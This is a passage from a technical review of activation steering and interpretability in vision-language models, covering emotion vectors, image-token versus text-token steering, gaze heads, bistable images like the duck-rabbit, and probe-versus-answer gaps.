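In Qwen, joy steering also worked when the prompt included an image or a recording. The classifier's estimate of joy rose by 0.334 on average for 102 photographs and by 0.670 for 100 clips of acted speech. For one photograph labelled "anger", the estimated probability of joy in the description went from 0.00 to 0.99. Because the researchers added the vector at text positions, the results show that the model will write joyfully about an angry picture, but not that it interprets the picture as joyful. The measured effect also depends on the evaluator. When GPT-5.5 rated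 the replies to 150 text prompts, the increase in joy was 0.246, and the increases for sadness and anger were only about 0.02.

### Image tokens work best early

Rajaram and colleagues found almost the opposite in LLaVA-1.6. When they added vectors for ImageNet classes at the image positions, steering worked best in the early layers and weakened with depth. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each reply for coherence and for how far it had moved toward the target class.

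They suspected that later layers no longer use the image tokens. To check, they set the residual stream to zero at every image position, one layer at a time. This ruined the replies in early layers but barely changed their coherence after layer 12 of the 32. They conclude that the model has transferred the image information to the text positions by then.

The coherence score is a weak test of that conclusion. The human graders who checked the automatic ratings picked the more grammatical of two replies, so the score mostly reflects whether the text is well formed. A model that no longer used information from the image could still write a grammatical sentence about something else. Rating whether the replies still described the right object would have been a better test.

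Other research suggests that the cut-off is less sharp. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B still attends heavily to image tokens in layers 19 to 26, where object names also begin to rank higher in the logit lens. This attention doesn't prove that the model needs those tokens, because some of the information it picks up from them may already be in the text positions. The decline in steering is probably better evidence than the zeroing test, because the steering score depends on the content of the reply.

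Rajaram and colleagues also compared different vectors at the same positions. They took one set from the unembedding vectors for class names and another from the language model's activations when it read those names as text. Both sets represented the target class in some form, but neither did better than random vectors. Vectors calculated from images worked at the same positions, so the problem was the vectors rather than the location, as the "wrong vector" explanation predicts. A direction for the word "young" therefore may not work on the image tokens of a young face.

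### Which tokens carry the information?

The two studies conflict only if we compare the layers they steer and ignore the token positions. Steering an image token affects the output only through attention in later layers. Suppose attention carries a certain detail from the image tokens to the text tokens in layers 5 to 14. This favors steering the image tokens early, because a vector added after layer 3 is present for all ten of those layers, while one added after layer 12 is present for only the last two.

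When the vector is added at the position where the model is writing its reply, the middle layers are more likely to work than the first or last ones. The vector's effect doesn't have to reach that position from another token, but the model still needs enough later layers to turn it into a suitable choice of words, which rules out the last layers. Steering may also fail in the earliest layers, perhaps because the activations used to build the vector don't yet represent the concept in the form that later layers use.

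Wang and Xu's comparison of positions fits this account, because steering the object's name stopped working in late layers where steering the last token still worked. However, the joy and ImageNet experiments used different models, concepts and measures of strength. A direct test would be to add the same kind of joy vector at Qwen's image positions, layer by layer. If the account is right, the best layer should move earlier.

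### Image tokens and the last token in traffic scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues used the probes from their study of street scenes as steering vectors, generally at the earliest language-model layer where the probe was accurate. When that was the first layer, they steered only the image tokens. They steered later layers to change which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on or which of a truck's blinkers was on, and added a vector to the last token as well as the image tokens. In two published examples, they steered layer 27.

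The researchers asked each model to describe up to 50 scenes per test. They tried five steering strengths and counted a success if at least one changed the description as intended and left the rest of it accurate. The table separates DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, from the other five models.

| Intended change | Tokens steered | Success in five models | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
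| Presence of a pedestrian | Image | 94–100% | 40 of 40 |
| Presence of a traffic barrel | Image | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| One pedestrian to two | Image | 74–98% | 3 of 38 |
| One barrel to two | Image | 43–71% | 0 of 5 |
| Left or right blinker | Image and last | 77–100% | 15 of 17 |
| Side of the road | Image and last | 88–100% | 45 of 45 |

According to Theodoridis and colleagues, steering only the image tokens isn't enough in later layers, because the last token already contains the relevant information. This agrees with the account above, but they give no success rates for steering the image tokens alone or the last token alone. They describe finding the best placement as outside the experiment's scope. They also report no results for random vectors, and this omission matters most for changes between two likely words, such as "left" and "right".

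The blinker results show that a model can fail to use a direction properly even though the direction affects its output. InternVL3.5 answered only 50% of blinker questions correctly, no better than guessing, while a probe on its last layer was 99.9% accurate. Steering still changed the blinker in 26 of 31 descriptions. Steering may have shifted the activations by more than the usual difference between a left-blinker picture and a right-blinker picture, so it could overcome an answer margin that the picture alone couldn't.

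Steering didn't have the expected effect on orientation, such as which way a pedestrian was facing. The probes hadn't found a reliable direction for orientation in the model's activations, so steering probably failed because the vector was poor.

The scoring rule matters for the young/old drawings too. The researchers excluded a scene if the original description didn't mention the feature, because steering then had nothing visible to change. They also had to tell the models to mention the blinkers. All seven young/old drawings in Agate's steering experiment count as failures there, but the exclusion rule would drop them because none of their captions mentioned age before steering.

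### One token that decides what comes next

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered a single output token of AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot using camera images and a written instruction. At each step, the first token of the model's output determines whether it writes out its reasoning or gives an action straight away. The model reasoned in 12% of steps with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower down.

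The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for reasoning and for acting, then added it at one layer, at the first output token, in 306 situations recorded with the fisheye camera.

| Vector | α = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward reasoning | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

We would expect this steady rise if the situations had different answer margins, because those with the smallest margins would flip first. Random vectors didn't have this effect, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its size. The result is much clearer than the change from two to four rabbit captions in Agate's experiment. But the model chooses between reasoning and acting at a known token, whereas a caption can mention a woman's age at several points or not at all. Makowski and colleagues don't name the layer they steered or compare it with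 others, so we can't tell from the study whether other layers would have failed.

They also tried steering on a real robot. The model first ran unsteered, and if an operator judged that it had failed, the researchers applied the vector at α = 3. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which matches 16 successes in 43 trials followed by 16 recoveries in the other 27. Steering could not lower the success rate because it began only after a failure. Some of the failed runs might also have succeeded if given a second chance without steering, but the researchers don't report such a control.

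In a different navigation model, DualVLN, fixing individual neurons linked to the word "left" at higher values and those linked to "right" at lower values increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. These neurons affected the model's choices even though it was trained to output arrows instead of the words. The test covered only five routes.

### Changing where the model looks

All of these methods change what a token contains, but it is also possible to change which tokens the model attends to. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) tried both approaches on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six-panel comic strips.

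They began with a steering vector. They put a random letter on each comic panel and asked the model for the letter on a particular one, such as the second. In half the runs, they first told the model to read the comic in reverse. They subtracted the mean activations without this instruction from those with it to get a "read in reverse" vector, which they added while asking ordinary questions. Adding it at layers 20 to 28 of the 36 made the model count panels from the other end, but adding it at other layers had no effect.

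Of the vectors built in the same way for all 720 possible panel orders, only the one for reverse order steered strongly, with a success rate of 91.3%. Yet the model can easily find any panel when asked. The other vectors therefore more likely failed because the model doesn't use a single direction in the residual stream to choose a panel than because a later stage blocked those answers.

Gandikota and Bau looked for the choice in the attention heads instead. They asked about each panel in turn and gave every head a gaze score:

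gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Here A₁₁ is the share of the head's attention that goes to panel 1 when the question is about panel 1, and so on. A head with 30% of its attention always on the correct panel scores 0.3. A head with very little attention on the image scores close to zero, even if that attention is on the correct panel. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 20 to 28, the same range where the reverse vector worked.

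The intervention blocked attention from the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, to every panel except one, and left their attention to text unchanged. When the question was about the strip as a whole, the answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 tests, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It did so in 79.4% of tests when the question was about an unspecified panel. The same change to randomly chosen heads didn't redirect the answers, and applying it to every head produced nonsense.

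When the researchers switched the target panel every 50 tokens during one reply, the model kept numbering its descriptions in order, but their content followed the panel the heads were attending to. The method also worked on ordinary photographs and in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Some models with frozen vision encoders had no comparable set of heads.

Knowing which parts of an image a model attends to explains only part of how it answers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 heads that read the relevant part of an image in a different task, and 23 of them were among the published top 100 gaze heads. None of the 16 heads it linked to the choice of language were in that top 100. The one InternVL3 head that changed answers in Zhang's patching experiment gives only 0.3% of its attention to image tokens, so redirecting that attention would have little effect.

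Gaze heads select between image regions, but both interpretations of a bistable image come from the same drawing. The duck-rabbit may still allow a version of this test, because Takatsuki and colleagues found that the logit lens decoded some of its image tokens as "bird" and others as "rabbit". Directing the gaze heads to the "rabbit" tokens might flip the caption without changing the encoder's output. The test may be harder with the young/old drawings, because the same line forms the young woman's jaw and the old woman's nose.

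### Steering the language model on the young/old drawings

None of these studies steered the language model on the young/old drawings, and Agate steered only the vision encoder. To test this, an experimenter could use Agate's 54 unambiguous portraits of young and old women to compute a difference of means at every layer of the language model. The experimenter could then add it to the image tokens in the early layers and, separately, to the caption tokens in the middle layers, and should measure the scores for "young" and "old" as well as the captions.

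If steering worked at the caption tokens but not at the image tokens, the likely obstacle would be the transfer from image to text. If it worked at both, the problem would most likely be Agate's encoder vectors. If it failed at both, the new vector would need the same check as Agate's, on pictures the model already describes in terms of age.

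## Does a different question or a vector fitted to each input succeed?

Rewording the question is an easier way to look for an obstacle than moving the steering vector, because it leaves the image tokens unchanged in LLaVA and similar models. If a new wording produces an answer that steering couldn't, the later layers could already give that answer, and the obstacle depends on the wording. A vector fitted to each image allows a similar test. If it succeeds where a fixed vector failed, the fixed vector was at least part of the problem. If neither change helps, a permanent limit in the later layers becomes more likely.

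A new question can also succeed without the model relying on the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision–Language Models See or Guess?* that vision-language models often answer from the question's phrasing and memorized knowledge instead. An experiment with reworded questions therefore has to show that the new answer still depends on the image.

### Hints about the duck-rabbit

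Takatsuki and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list the animals in the duck-rabbit and added a hint to the question. "It starts with 'r'" made "rabbit" much more probable. Hints about meaning, such as "It's Easter", also made the intended answer more probable, but by less. The researchers then gave the same hints with pictures that showed only the other animal. A hint toward "rabbit" had almost no effect on a picture of a duck, so the hints could only shift the model between answers that the picture already supported.

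The threshold account explains this result without assuming that the model compares the hint with the picture. "Duck" presumably scores only slightly higher than "rabbit" for the duck-rabbit, but much higher for a plain picture of a duck. The same push toward "rabbit" could therefore change the first answer and have almost no effect on the second.

A hint might affect the answer by changing how the model attends to the image. In attention, a text position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each image position, so a hint could alter the queries and draw more information from the rabbit's features. Takatsuki and colleagues tested this by replacing the queries from a run with a real hint with those from a run with a useless one ("It starts with 'x'"). The replacement accounted for only about 3% of the hint's effect. Most of the effect passed from the hint's tokens to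 the last token of the text, mainly in layers 15 to 20. This is less surprising for a spelling hint, which describes the word rather than the animal, than it would be for a hint about Easter.

So a few words of text can flip the answer while the image tokens, and most of the information the model extracts from them, stay the same. The later layers are not fixed on the answer "duck". Agate's forced-choice prompt, which made the model choose between interpretations it had left out of its captions, supports the more general conclusion that the model is not fixed on one interpretation. But that experiment had no equivalent of the duck-only picture, such as an unambiguous portrait of an old woman.

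### One animal or two

The models almost always named a single animal. When Takatsuki and colleagues started the reply with "I see a bird", the model was more likely to end the sentence there than to add a rabbit. For the generated pictures that resemble the duck-rabbit, replies naming more than one animal received about 10% of the probability, even where the two interpretations were evenly balanced. Such replies received at least 98% when the picture showed a duck beside a rabbit.

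The model rarely names both animals in its caption of the duck-rabbit, so a vector has to replace one noun with the other rather than add "and a rabbit."

The models may name only one animal because they count only one object in the picture. All five LLaVA models in the study answered "1" when asked how many objects the duck-rabbit contained, with probabilities of 0.88 to 0.99. For another ambiguous picture, in which a raven and a bear share an outline as figure and background, three of the models gave "1" a lower probability, and 43–51% of their probability went to replies that named both animals. The other two still gave "1" a high probability and named only one animal. Some models also became more likely to name both animals when told that there were two, so in those models naming one animal is a default that the question can change.

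### Comparisons with people

Takatsuki and colleagues compared the models with published results on human observers. A red circle near the rabbit's mouth raised the score for "rabbit", and one near the duck's beak raised the score for "duck". The resulting map looked similar to a map of where people fixate when they report each animal. The similarity is limited to reports, since people's interpretation alternates as they keep looking, while these models encode a fixed image once and write an answer.

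The earlier benchmark, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, found little agreement between models and people. It compared twelve models with three students, who reported which interpretation they saw first, and with a published experiment in which 70 people viewed eight versions of the face-or-vase drawing. People's preference for the vase depended on the version, but the models did not favor the vase in the versions where people saw it most often. The two studies differ partly because they compared different things, and a model can share people's sensitivity to rotation or to a hint without sharing their first impression.

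The benchmark also tested seven prompts and replaced the names of the interpretations with synonyms. According to its abstract, wording influenced the models more than changes to the image did. The results are weaker than that claim, since synonyms generally had a mild effect and prompts had little effect on average. Synonyms had the largest effect on a picture that can be seen as either a beggar or a grimacing face. When "panhandler" replaced "beggar", the models favored the face much more, probably because "panhandler" is a rare word. The test scored each label by its probability, so a rare label could score lower for reasons unrelated to the picture.

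The paper attributes such effects to the language model's expectations. However, two versions of CLIP, which has no language model of the kind that writes captions, were among the models whose preferences varied most with the prompt. LLaVA's preferences varied less. This doesn't conflict with the strong effects of hints in LLaVA, because the benchmark mostly reworded a neutral request, whereas a hint such as "It starts with 'r'" favors one answer.

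The researchers increased the color tint until the image was monochrome, and most models kept similar preferences. If nothing of the drawing remained at that point, those preferences came from the labels. Agate's model might also rely on the labels when a question forces it to choose between "young" and "old".

### Telling a model to use or ignore the picture

The most direct way to reword the question is to tell the model whether to trust the image or its own knowledge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested this with WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples in which the picture contradicts ordinary knowledge. The model answers the same question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower in a desert, the model passes if it scores "desert" above "cityscape" the first time and below it the second.

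The table gives average results for six models, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often the same answer came out ahead in both runs.

| Condition | Favors the picture's answer when it should | Favors the usual answer when it should | Passes both | Same answer ahead both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, original model | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% | 85.2% |
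| Instruction, fine-tuned model | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| Learned vector, no instruction | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% | 56.9% |
| Instruction, a sentence instead of the picture | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% | 56.6% |

The original models rarely did the opposite of what the instruction asked (0.1% of examples). They failed because the instruction didn't change which answer was ahead. The picture's answer led both times in 31.0% of examples, and the usual answer did in 54.2%. Like a count of flips, these figures can't show whether the instruction moved the scores partway.

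Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples raised the pass rate to 52.7%. All the examples came from one type of question, about an object's surroundings or other typical features, but the models also improved on questions about color and size. Training could therefore largely correct the original failure to follow the instruction.

Scores improved least on the counting and weight questions. The original models passed only 2.8% of the counting questions and 0.5% of the weight questions. When a sentence stating the altered fact replaced the picture, they passed 60.4% and 29.2%. The sentence makes the task much easier because the model no longer has to count legs or interpret a balance scale.

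Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode the visual facts but can't control how much they rely on them. To support the first half, they trained a network to redraw pictures from the image tokens after the language model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it hadn't learned to draw animals with the wrong number of legs. Even so, 93–98% of the redrawn animals had the altered number. But no later layer reads these image tokens, so their content can't affect the answer. The experiment shows that the information survives, but leaves open whether the model could use it in that form. An appendix attributes the differences between question types to access to the visual evidence rather than to the later decision, which fits poorly with the main conclusion.

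### Where the instruction takes effect

Li and colleagues then used activation patching to find the layers where the instruction changes the answer. They copied the attention outputs at the last text position from the "use the image" run into the "ignore the image" run, and vice versa. They searched for a band of neighboring layers where this copying reversed the preference. The bands lay in the middle to upper part of all six models. The widest, in Qwen3.5-4B, covered 12 layers, from 10 to 21.

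The patching experiments used the fine-tuned models because the original ones followed both instructions on too few examples. Fine-tuning may have strengthened or even created the effect in those layers. The bands show where a model can settle the question after learning to follow the instruction, which may not be where the original model fails to settle it.

Next, they trained a single direction in this region to encode the choice between picture and prior knowledge. They applied it to the original models without any instruction, setting the activation's value along that direction to one constant for "picture" and another for "prior". The pass rate rose to 37.7%, and all six models did better than with the written instruction, by 14 to 35 points. An intervention at one point in the language model can therefore change whether the model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge, even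 when it mostly failed to follow the same request in words.

The learned direction reached a pass rate of 37.7%, compared with 5.9% for a random direction, which strongly favors the learned direction. Li and colleagues instead compare the random direction with the written instruction, which reached 14.7%, and conclude that the random direction disrupted the model. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the baseline without an instruction or a vector is exactly zero. The model then receives the same input twice and must favor the same answer both times, so the random direction did slightly better than no intervention.

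The gain is smaller in written answers. When Li and colleagues required the model to write the correct answer both times, the original models passed 8.2% of the time with instructions and 17.9% with the vector. Some failures were only differences in wording, such as "emerald" for "green". But in many cases the model's preference evidently changed without the model writing the expected answer.

For the blue banana, a direction of this kind might make the model rely more on the picture and answer "blue". It would be less useful for a bistable drawing, because the picture supports both "young" and "old", so relying on it more doesn't favor either.

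### Separating a biased output from a deeper failure

Some failures disappear after a correction to the final scores. Suppose a model gives the letter A an extra 2 points on every multiple-choice question, and the picture adds 1 point to B. The model answers A, even though a linear probe may correctly read out B. Subtracting 2 from A's score changes the answer to B, so the gap between probe and answer doesn't show that something blocked the picture's information from reaching the output.

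Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, calibrated the output scores before drawing conclusions, following a warning from work on text models that a gap is not evidence of a deeper failure if calibration closes it. In the paper's main task, the first image contains four shapes, one of them marked, and the second contains the same four in new positions. The model has to say which shape in the second image matches the marked one. Some sets consist of random squiggles and others of shapes with familiar names. A probe reads the residual stream at the position where the model gives its answer, so it has access only to information that is also available to the model there.

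The table shows how far the probe's accuracy exceeded the model's after calibration, in percentage points.

| Model | Squiggles | Nameable shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +6.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +21.3 | +19.0 |

In the small model, no gap remained for nameable shapes. In the larger model, about 20 points of the probe's advantage remained for both kinds of shape, so a preference for certain letters can't explain that remaining advantage.

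Zhang then tried to close this gap by steering along the directions that the probe reads. Doubling, quadrupling or removing the activation's component in those directions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Steering along the probe's direction toward a different answer changed at most 1.6% of answers, no more than steering along random directions did. These results held in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They are stronger evidence for a readable but unused feature than the failed patches in *Encoded but Disconnected*, because Zhang steered toward a different answer from the one the probe had read.

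Zhang also tested a direction taken from the output side, which raises the score of another letter. A strong push in this direction at the same layer and position switched 2.8–3.8% of answers about the synthetic shapes. It switched 9.6–18.6% on a task with photographs, where the model matches the same point in two views of a scene. Random directions of equal length switched at most 0.4% and 1.8%, respectively. The later layers therefore responded to some changes at this point, though weakly, and the probe's direction was a poor choice of vector.

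Another failure seems to depend on whether the question combines two steps. With nameable shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape in the first image and find the letter of a named shape in the second. Its accuracies on the two steps multiply to about 82%, but it answered only 63% of the combined questions correctly. Asking the two questions separately, and using the name from the first answer in the second question, should therefore correct some of the wrong answers.

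No single remedy can fix every failure, as a harder task shows. In this task, the model has to match the same part of two different objects, such as the pedals of two bicycles. Comparing the image tokens could partly recover the answer, but the answer never reached the position where the model replies, so a vector added there would have nothing to strengthen. Training 32 attention heads that compare the two images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads.

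### Do "young" and "old" need names?

According to *VLMs Need Words*, vision-language models leave visual details unused because they lack names for what they see. A model that has a name for something can compare names instead of appearances, but without one it often produces a vague or false description.

The evidence comes from matching tasks much like Zhang's. With photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B matched parts with well-known names correctly in 53.8% of cases and parts without names in 40.3%. Comparing the model's internal vectors gave higher accuracy on both, at 68.6% and 61.6%. With shapes, the model's accuracy was 99.7% for familiar ones but only 57.1% for squiggles.

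The researchers then taught two smaller models arbitrary names for the squiggles and tested them on the original matching task. The training included no comparisons of shapes between images.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings of characters | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped, though the two models benefited most from different sets. So having a name can make visual information usable, but models can also learn to compare shapes without names. When the researchers trained the two models on the matching task itself, both reached 98.7% accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity and at least 99% on the simplest mazes, a kind of shape they hadn't seen in training. Accuracy was much lower on the most complex shapes.

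Zhang disputes that names explain the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. Names improved the model's answers in Zhang's tests too, but they improved the probe's accuracy by about as much. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap for squiggles differed from the gap for nameable shapes by only 1.8 points. *VLMs Need Words* found a large difference because it compared the vector at the marked shape with the vector at each option, using locations supplied by the experimenter. Since the matching shapes were exact copies, this comparison was nearly perfect even at the vision encoder's output. It therefore measured what the input contained more than what the language model could use to answer. Zhang's probe is fairer in this respect. Both studies still found that models match named shapes more accurately.

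In its simplest form, the account doesn't fit the young/old drawings, because "young" and "old" are common words. But the model may not connect those words with the lines in the drawing, because the features that suggest age depend on whether a line is a jaw or a nose. If the model doesn't clearly represent the line as either one, it may have no clear feature to link to "young" or "old". The researchers could look for this with the logit lens by checking whether any image tokens from the drawing come close to "young" or "old", and whether tokens from an ordinary portrait do.

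Another possibility is that "woman" is already a good enough name when the question doesn't ask for her age. Neither *VLMs Need Words* nor *Seen but Unsaid* tested age, so this is a guess. If it's right, a model asked to describe the woman and her age should mention an age, and steering toward "young" could then change it.

### Why one vector can help one picture and harm another

A fixed vector makes the same change to every activation, but its effect on the answer depends on the gradient g, which differs from picture to picture. Suppose g·v is 0.3 for one picture and −0.2 for another. At α = 5, the vector raises the target's score relative to its rival by about 1.5 in the first picture and lowers it by 1.0 in the second. A target that was 1.0 behind in the first picture now wins, and one that was 0.5 ahead in the second now loses. The average of g·v over the two pictures is 0.05, so an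 experimenter who looked only at the average would think the vector did almost nothing.

Corrections and new errors do appear together in practice, as they did when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered InternVL2 toward the colors in altered pictures.

The starting point also matters. Suppose the useful value along a unit direction u is about 4, and two activations start at −3 and 2. Adding 4u brings them to 1 and 6, too low in one case and too high in the other. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the value instead of adding to it:

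h ← h + (c − u·h)u

where c is the constant they choose. With c = 4, the rule adds 7u to the first activation and 2u to the second. The direction and the constant are the same for every picture, but the size of the change depends on the input. It is a simple form of input-dependent steering, and part of its success may come from this. A comparison with adding the same u at a fixed strength would show how much.

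Setting the value can't correct a direction that has the wrong effect on a picture. For that, the direction itself has to change.

### Vectors fitted to each input

Learn-to-Steer (L2S), a 2025 method for multimodal models, predicts a separate vector for each input. During training, the experimenter runs the model on each input with two prompts written for it, one that brings out the desired behavior and one that brings out the opposite. The difference between the two resulting activations is the vector for that input. Since nobody knows the right prompts for a new input in advance, a small network learns to predict the vector from the input's activation. L2S reduced false statements about images and made answers safer, and it did better than fixed vectors.

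The contrasting prompts are useful where the right behavior varies. The safe reply to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, but for a medical question it may be advice to see a doctor, and one vector would have to represent both behaviors. The young/old drawings call for the same word each time, so they give less reason to expect a gain. The features that suggest youth could still vary from one drawing to another.

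The SteerVLM module that Sivakumar and colleagues trained goes further by adapting the change to every token. It first estimates which parts of the current activation are relevant to the contrast between its two opposed prompts and which to leave unchanged. It then strengthens some patterns and suppresses others. It repeats this process at several layers of the language model.

Earlier methods add the same vector at every token and require the experimenter to find a good layer first. Sivakumar and colleagues designed their method to avoid both constraints. They also built a dataset, VNIA, to train and test steering in vision-language models. They argue that changing activations can steer a model's replies more effectively than prompts alone.

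The module acts after the projector, so a success would show that the language model can express the target behavior, but not that the encoder's output contained the evidence. If such a module made LLaVA write "a young woman" for one of Agate's drawings, it might only have learned to add "young" before "woman". To check, an experimenter would need to apply it to a clear portrait of an old woman and to a picture without a person. If it produced "young woman" for all three, it would be adding the words regardless of the picture.

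A fitted vector is therefore weaker evidence about the original obstacle than a reworded question, which uses only abilities that the model already has.

### Steering according to the current margin

Flip-Direction Steering, a method from September 2026, decides whether to steer based on the margin between possible answers at the current token. This should avoid unnecessary changes where the model's choice is already secure. Surprisingly, the initial margin barely predicted which answers flipped. The probability of a flip varied only from 0.48 to 0.60.

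If every input received the same push, the probability of a flip would drop from 1 to 0 where the margin exceeds the push. The push must therefore differ between inputs. These differences may be large enough to hide the effect of the margin, or inputs with large margins may also receive larger pushes.

The gate could also contribute to the flat line. If it admits only a limited range of margins, the margins of the remaining inputs are too similar to distinguish them. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the inequality α(g·v) > m, but it weakens the common shortcut of assuming that the duck-rabbits flipped because their margins were small and the young/old drawings didn't flip because theirs were large.

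### Vectors made from text alone

Text is a convenient source of steering vectors because an experimenter can write two contrasting sentences instead of collecting two sets of pictures. Sivakumar and colleagues give their module opposed prompts of this kind, and a training step then adapts the contrast to each token.

Without that step, a vector made from text can fail at image positions, as Rajaram and colleagues found with vectors based on object names. A text vector should be more likely to work at text positions. The hints in the duck-rabbit experiment already work there, since their effect reaches the last text token in layers 15 to 20 without much change in what the model extracts from the picture.

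An experimenter could turn such a hint into a vector by subtracting the activations for "It starts with 'x'" from those for "It starts with 'r'", and adding the difference at the last text token of the original question. If this flipped the answer for the duck-rabbit but had no effect on a picture of a duck, the vector would have the same limits as the hint. If the model answered "rabbit" for both pictures, the vector would be supplying the word without support from the picture. For the young/old drawings, a vector made from "Mention that she is young" would probably be more likely to supply the answer this way, because the instruction contains it. A vector made from "Mention her age" would be a better test, because that instruction asks for an age without specifying which.
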